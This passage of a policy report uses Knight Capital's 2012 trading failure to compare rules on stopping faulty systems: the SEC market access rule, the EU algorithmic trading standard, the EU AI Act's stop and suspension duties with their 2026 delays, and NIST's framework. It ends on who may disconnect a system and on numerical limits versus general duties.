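| Automated emails | Rejected orders, with the error "Power Peg disabled" | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |
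| A $2 million limit on one account | Trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order | Exceeding the limit did not block new orders |
| PMON, a monitoring screen | Positions after each trade | It gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy |
| A price cap | Whether an order's price was more than 9.5% from the best market price | It did not cover orders received before the market opened, such as the 212 |

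Between 8:01 and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails to a group of staff. That is about one a minute, so the staff were not overloaded as Waymo's were in the power cut, but nobody had the job of acting on the messages. Even one email was strong evidence of a fault, because no order should have reached a function that Knight had abandoned nine years earlier.

The account limit would have worked fastest. If Knight's unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second. Senior staff saw a large volume of positions build up in the account when the market opened, but the account also held positions from other sources, and staff could not quickly tell where the new positions came from.

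A simpler check inside SMARS could have verified that the total number of shares traded for a customer never exceeded the number ordered. Like checking that a list is sorted, this takes only a few lines of code. Another part of Knight's system had already detected that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

Knight already used automatic shutdowns in one trading group, whose software stopped certain strategies when their profits or losses passed a limit. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when it accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders too.

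### The SEC's market access rule

The SEC had adopted a rule on such risks in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. It covers brokers and dealers with direct access to US stock markets. They must have controls that are "reasonably designed" to block

- orders that would take a customer or the firm past a credit or capital limit set in advance
- orders with an erroneous price or size, or that appear to be duplicates.

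These controls must act before an order reaches the market. Each firm sets its own limits. It must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

The rule governs orders, so it does not specify which program a firm should switch off. However, the SEC found that under the rule's general duty to manage risk, Knight needed clear guidance for its technology staff on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

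Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under this rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the loss gave other firms a much stronger reason to improve their controls. The rule is more useful for protecting other investors, whose losses a firm might otherwise ignore.

### The European standard for algorithmic trading

The EU's rules are more detailed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets technical standards for investment firms that trade by algorithm. Several of these standards correspond to particular weaknesses at Knight, although the regulation does not mention the firm.

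| Requirement | Corresponding weakness at Knight |
|---|---|
| A person chosen by senior management reviews every material change before it goes live | Nobody checked the eighth server |
| The firm can identify which algorithm, trader, desk or client is responsible for each order | Staff could not tell where the positions came from |
| Monitoring systems give alerts within five seconds of the relevant event | The monitoring screen gave no alerts |
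| After a set number of repeated executions, software disables the trading system until a designated person re-enables it | Power Peg repeated its orders without limit |
| The firm has plans for shutting down the algorithm or system concerned | Staff had no procedure for such an incident |

The best-known requirement is the "kill functionality", which means a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the exchanges it uses. The control is selective because a firm can cancel some orders and leave others in place. To do this, the firm needs to know which algorithm sent which order, though it could still cancel everything without that knowledge.

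At Knight, cancelling orders alone would have achieved little. SMARS had already completed millions of trades, which the kill function does not reverse, and Power Peg would have continued to send new orders. The limit on repeated executions would have been far more effective. If Knight had allowed at most 100 trades per customer order, Power Peg could have made only about 0.5% of the trades it did, even if reaching the limit had stopped only that order. The regulation requires firms to disable the whole trading system once the limit is reached, which would have reduced the number of trades further.

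The regulation sets a five-second deadline for the alert but requires a response only "as soon as possible". Averaged over the 45 minutes, Knight's eventual loss grew by about $850,000 every five seconds. At that rate, if a person had taken five minutes to disconnect SMARS after an alert, the loss would have grown by another $51 million.

After a firm stops a trading system, it still has to deal with its open orders and positions. After 45 minutes, Knight held positions worth billions of dollars that it had to unwind. The regulation therefore requires firms to have fallback arrangements for managing outstanding orders and positions, and to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market. Firms must test these arrangements every year. They must also test whether their systems and controls can handle twice the highest number of messages and trades of the past six months. Such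 a test might have shown Knight that its monitoring screen fell behind when trading was heavy.

Despite detailed rules, national authorities had supervised matters such as pre-trade controls and testing differently, so ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, issued a briefing in February. The briefing also covers trading algorithms that use AI. According to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, supervisors should look at how a firm considers its use of AI in the annual self-assessment, and the firm should be able to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions. The kill switch and alert deadline requirements therefore already apply to compound AI systems that trade.

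### Stopping and suspension under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers many more uses, but its detailed duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The online shop's support assistant and most trading algorithms would almost certainly fall outside this category.

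The Act divides responsibility between providers, who develop a system or have it developed and put it on the market, and deployers, who use it in their work. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can detect anomalies and disregard or reverse the output. They must also be able to intervene in a system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

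The words "safe state" matter because stopping a system can itself be dangerous. A program that ranks job applicants can be stopped for a day with little harm, but a robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine is not in a safe state. The provider therefore has to work out what should happen after someone presses the stop button.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. It adds that robustness "may" be achieved through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, so a fallback is one possible method rather than a separate obligation. A recital, the part of an EU law that explains its purpose, comes closer to setting a threshold. The version on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts a system when it detects certain anomalies or when the system operates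 outside "certain predetermined boundaries". The Act does not specify those boundaries, and recitals do not create duties of their own.

Deployers have a more direct duty to stop using a system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to monitor a high-risk system and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities "without undue delay" and suspend its use. Read strictly, "without undue delay" applies only to the notice, but it would make little sense to report a danger promptly and keep using the system.

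Financial institutions can satisfy the monitoring duty by following their own sector's governance rules. This exception mentions monitoring but not suspension, so a bank would presumably still have to stop using a dangerous credit-scoring system.

The European Commission's *Article 20* requires providers to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system, as appropriate, if they have reason to think it breaks the Act's rules.

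### Can a deployer switch off only one part?

Suppose a company screens job applications with a high-risk system. One component reads scanned CVs and another ranks the candidates. The scan reader starts to miss lines of text, so applicants who sent scans get unfairly low scores. The selective remedy would be to turn off the scan reader, have staff read the scans, and keep the ranking component running for everyone else.

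The Act permits switching off a single faulty component but does not require it. The right to "intervene" in a system's operation is broad enough to include this, and a provider could correct a fault this way. But the deployer's duty is to suspend "that system", and the duty does not mention parts. A cautious deployer would stop all the screening, at least until the provider had confirmed that the other components were safe.

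Providers could prevent unnecessary shutdowns by explaining how to switch off a component and what to use instead in the instructions for use, which deployers must follow. If the instructions were for staff to read the scans themselves whenever the scan-reading component failed its checks, a deployer could make that change immediately. The duty to suspend would still apply if the remaining system was unsafe.

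Many providers also use components from other companies. Article 25 of the Act, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The duty covers AI models, tools and services, but not most free and open-source components. Such an agreement could specify how quickly a supplier must report a fault and who may cut the connection. These details would have helped Drift's customers, some of whom learned of the theft days after Salesloft revoked the tokens.

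### Dates after the 2026 amendments

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before many of the duties would have started.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
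| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU's reasons for the delay included late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities and procedures for checking compliance.

A system already on the market when the duties start to apply is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. If such a system is intended for public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design hasn't changed.

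This exemption could discourage repairs. If replacing an old system's faulty language model counts as a significant design change, the operator has to make the whole system comply with the Act, and can avoid that work by keeping the faulty model. A temporary fallback seems less likely to count as a design change, but operators would benefit from clear guidance.

### NIST's voluntary framework

The US has no general law like the AI Act. The closest federal counterpart is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the standards institute NIST. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists outcomes that organizations should aim for. Under one of these, MANAGE 2.4, an organization should have mechanisms in place, and responsibilities "assigned and understood", to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use.

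This trigger is broader than the AI Act's trigger for suspension because it does not require a danger to anyone. The faults that made Claude give worse programming answers in 2025 would meet it, but they would probably not have required suspension under the Act, even if Claude had counted as a high-risk system.

MANAGE 2.4 mentions only systems, but NIST's playbook of suggested actions extends it to components. The framework also calls for monitoring a system and its components while they are in use (MEASURE 2.4) and for documented risk controls on components, including those from other companies (MAP 4.2). An organization that followed all three items would have most of what it needs to switch off a single component.

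The framework sets no thresholds or deadlines. The NIST playbook states that it is not a checklist and that organizations may use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like. At the end of August 2026, NIST was still revising the framework and planned to update the playbook afterwards.

### How the duties compare

| Text | Who must act | Trigger | How fast | Part or whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
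| SEC market access rule | Brokers and dealers with market access | An order breaks a preset limit or looks erroneous | Before the order reaches the market | Blocks orders; names no software to shut off |
| EU trading standard | Firms that trade by algorithm | A preset limit, or signs of disorderly trading | Alerts within five seconds; action as soon as possible | Firms must be able to cancel some or all orders, and plan to shut down the algorithm or system concerned |
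| AI Act, oversight and robustness | Providers of high-risk systems | None; they build in the controls before sale | No deadline for stopping | A way to intervene in or interrupt the system; fallback optional |
| AI Act, suspension | Deployers of high-risk systems | Reason to think that use may endanger health, safety or rights | Notice without undue delay | Whole system |
| AI Act, correction | Providers of high-risk systems | Reason to think that the system breaks the Act's rules | Immediately | Whole system, though correcting one part may be enough |
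| NIST framework | Nobody; it is voluntary | Performance or outcomes inconsistent with intended use | No deadline | Systems; the playbook adds components |

Only the EU trading standard comes close to requiring selective shutdown, but it lets the firm decide whether to stop one algorithm or the whole trading system.

### Who decides to disconnect

Knight's team kept SMARS connected while it searched for the cause. With hindsight, this was clearly wrong. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading. Even if disconnecting SMARS had cost $100,000 a minute in lost business (an invented figure), any chance above 1% of stopping the losses would have justified it. But the team had no instructions on when to disconnect, and a technician may hesitate to shut down one of the company's main systems without permission.

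Under the EU trading standard, the trader in charge of an algorithm monitors it in real time, and so does a risk control function that does not report to that trader. Compliance staff must always have access to the kill function or be able to reach someone who does. Firms must also periodically test their contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours. Such a test would have helped San Francisco's dispatchers, who spent hours on hold with Waymo.

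Under the standard, software stops a trading system after too many repeated executions, but only a designated person can turn it back on. An ordinary circuit breaker reconnects a component automatically, which is reasonable for a search tool, where a failed trial call does little harm. In trading, each trial is a real purchase or sale, so it makes sense for someone to find out what went wrong before the system restarts. The support assistant's refund tool is closer to trading in this respect.

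The AI Act's requirement that overseers have "authority" is valuable for the same reason. A company could meet it on paper by naming someone who needs several managers' approval to shut the system off. A better assignment would state which signals justify disconnecting the system without further approval, who takes over when that person is unavailable, and who can restart the system.

### Numerical limits or general duties

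Knight's own compliance review provides the best argument for numerical limits, because it is much harder to be wrong about whether an alert arrived within five seconds than about whether controls are "reasonably designed", as the SEC's rule required. Before the rule took effect, staff from several departments assessed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied. The staff mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The rule's wording allowed Knight to believe sincerely that it complied, and the SEC corrected this belief only after the loss.

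The AI Act's general wording creates a similar risk. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's provisions on robustness. Neither providers nor regulators can easily tell when a provider has done enough to make a system "as resilient as possible", as the Act requires.

General duties can cover faults that nobody anticipated. The SEC's rule sets no procedure for copying code to eight servers, but its broad duty to manage risk allowed the SEC to penalize Knight for not checking the copies. A rule made up only of numerical limits would not have covered that failure. General duties can also vary with the stakes. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes setting requirements such as human oversight and robustness according to how severe and how uncertain a risk is.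 A single number for every high-risk system would be too strict for some and too lax for others.

Trading is also unusually easy to measure because prices, order sizes and positions are exact numbers that a computer can check immediately. Detecting a drop in the quality of an AI system's answers often takes hundreds of test questions, which can take hours to run, so a five-second deadline for alerts would be pointless for such a fault.

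But the two approaches are less opposed than they seem, because the trading rules prescribe very few values and mostly require each firm to choose limits in advance and connect them to automatic controls. Knight had a $2 million account limit, but it was useless because exceeding it triggered no automatic response.

The same method would suit many high-risk AI systems. In the recruitment example, suppose 40% of applicants normally pass the first screening, whether they send scans or typed files. The provider could have the system compare the rates and send all scans to staff if fewer than 28% of the last 200 scanned applications passed. If the scan reader is working properly, a given batch of 200 would fall below that limit by chance only a few times in 10,000. If a fault halves the pass rate to 20%, the check would detect it in almost every such batch. Real applicants vary more than this,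 so the provider would need to set the limit from its own data.

A law could require a documented limit, an automatic action and a named person for each important component without prescribing the 28%. The AI Act does not explicitly require this, but the technical standards still in preparation could.
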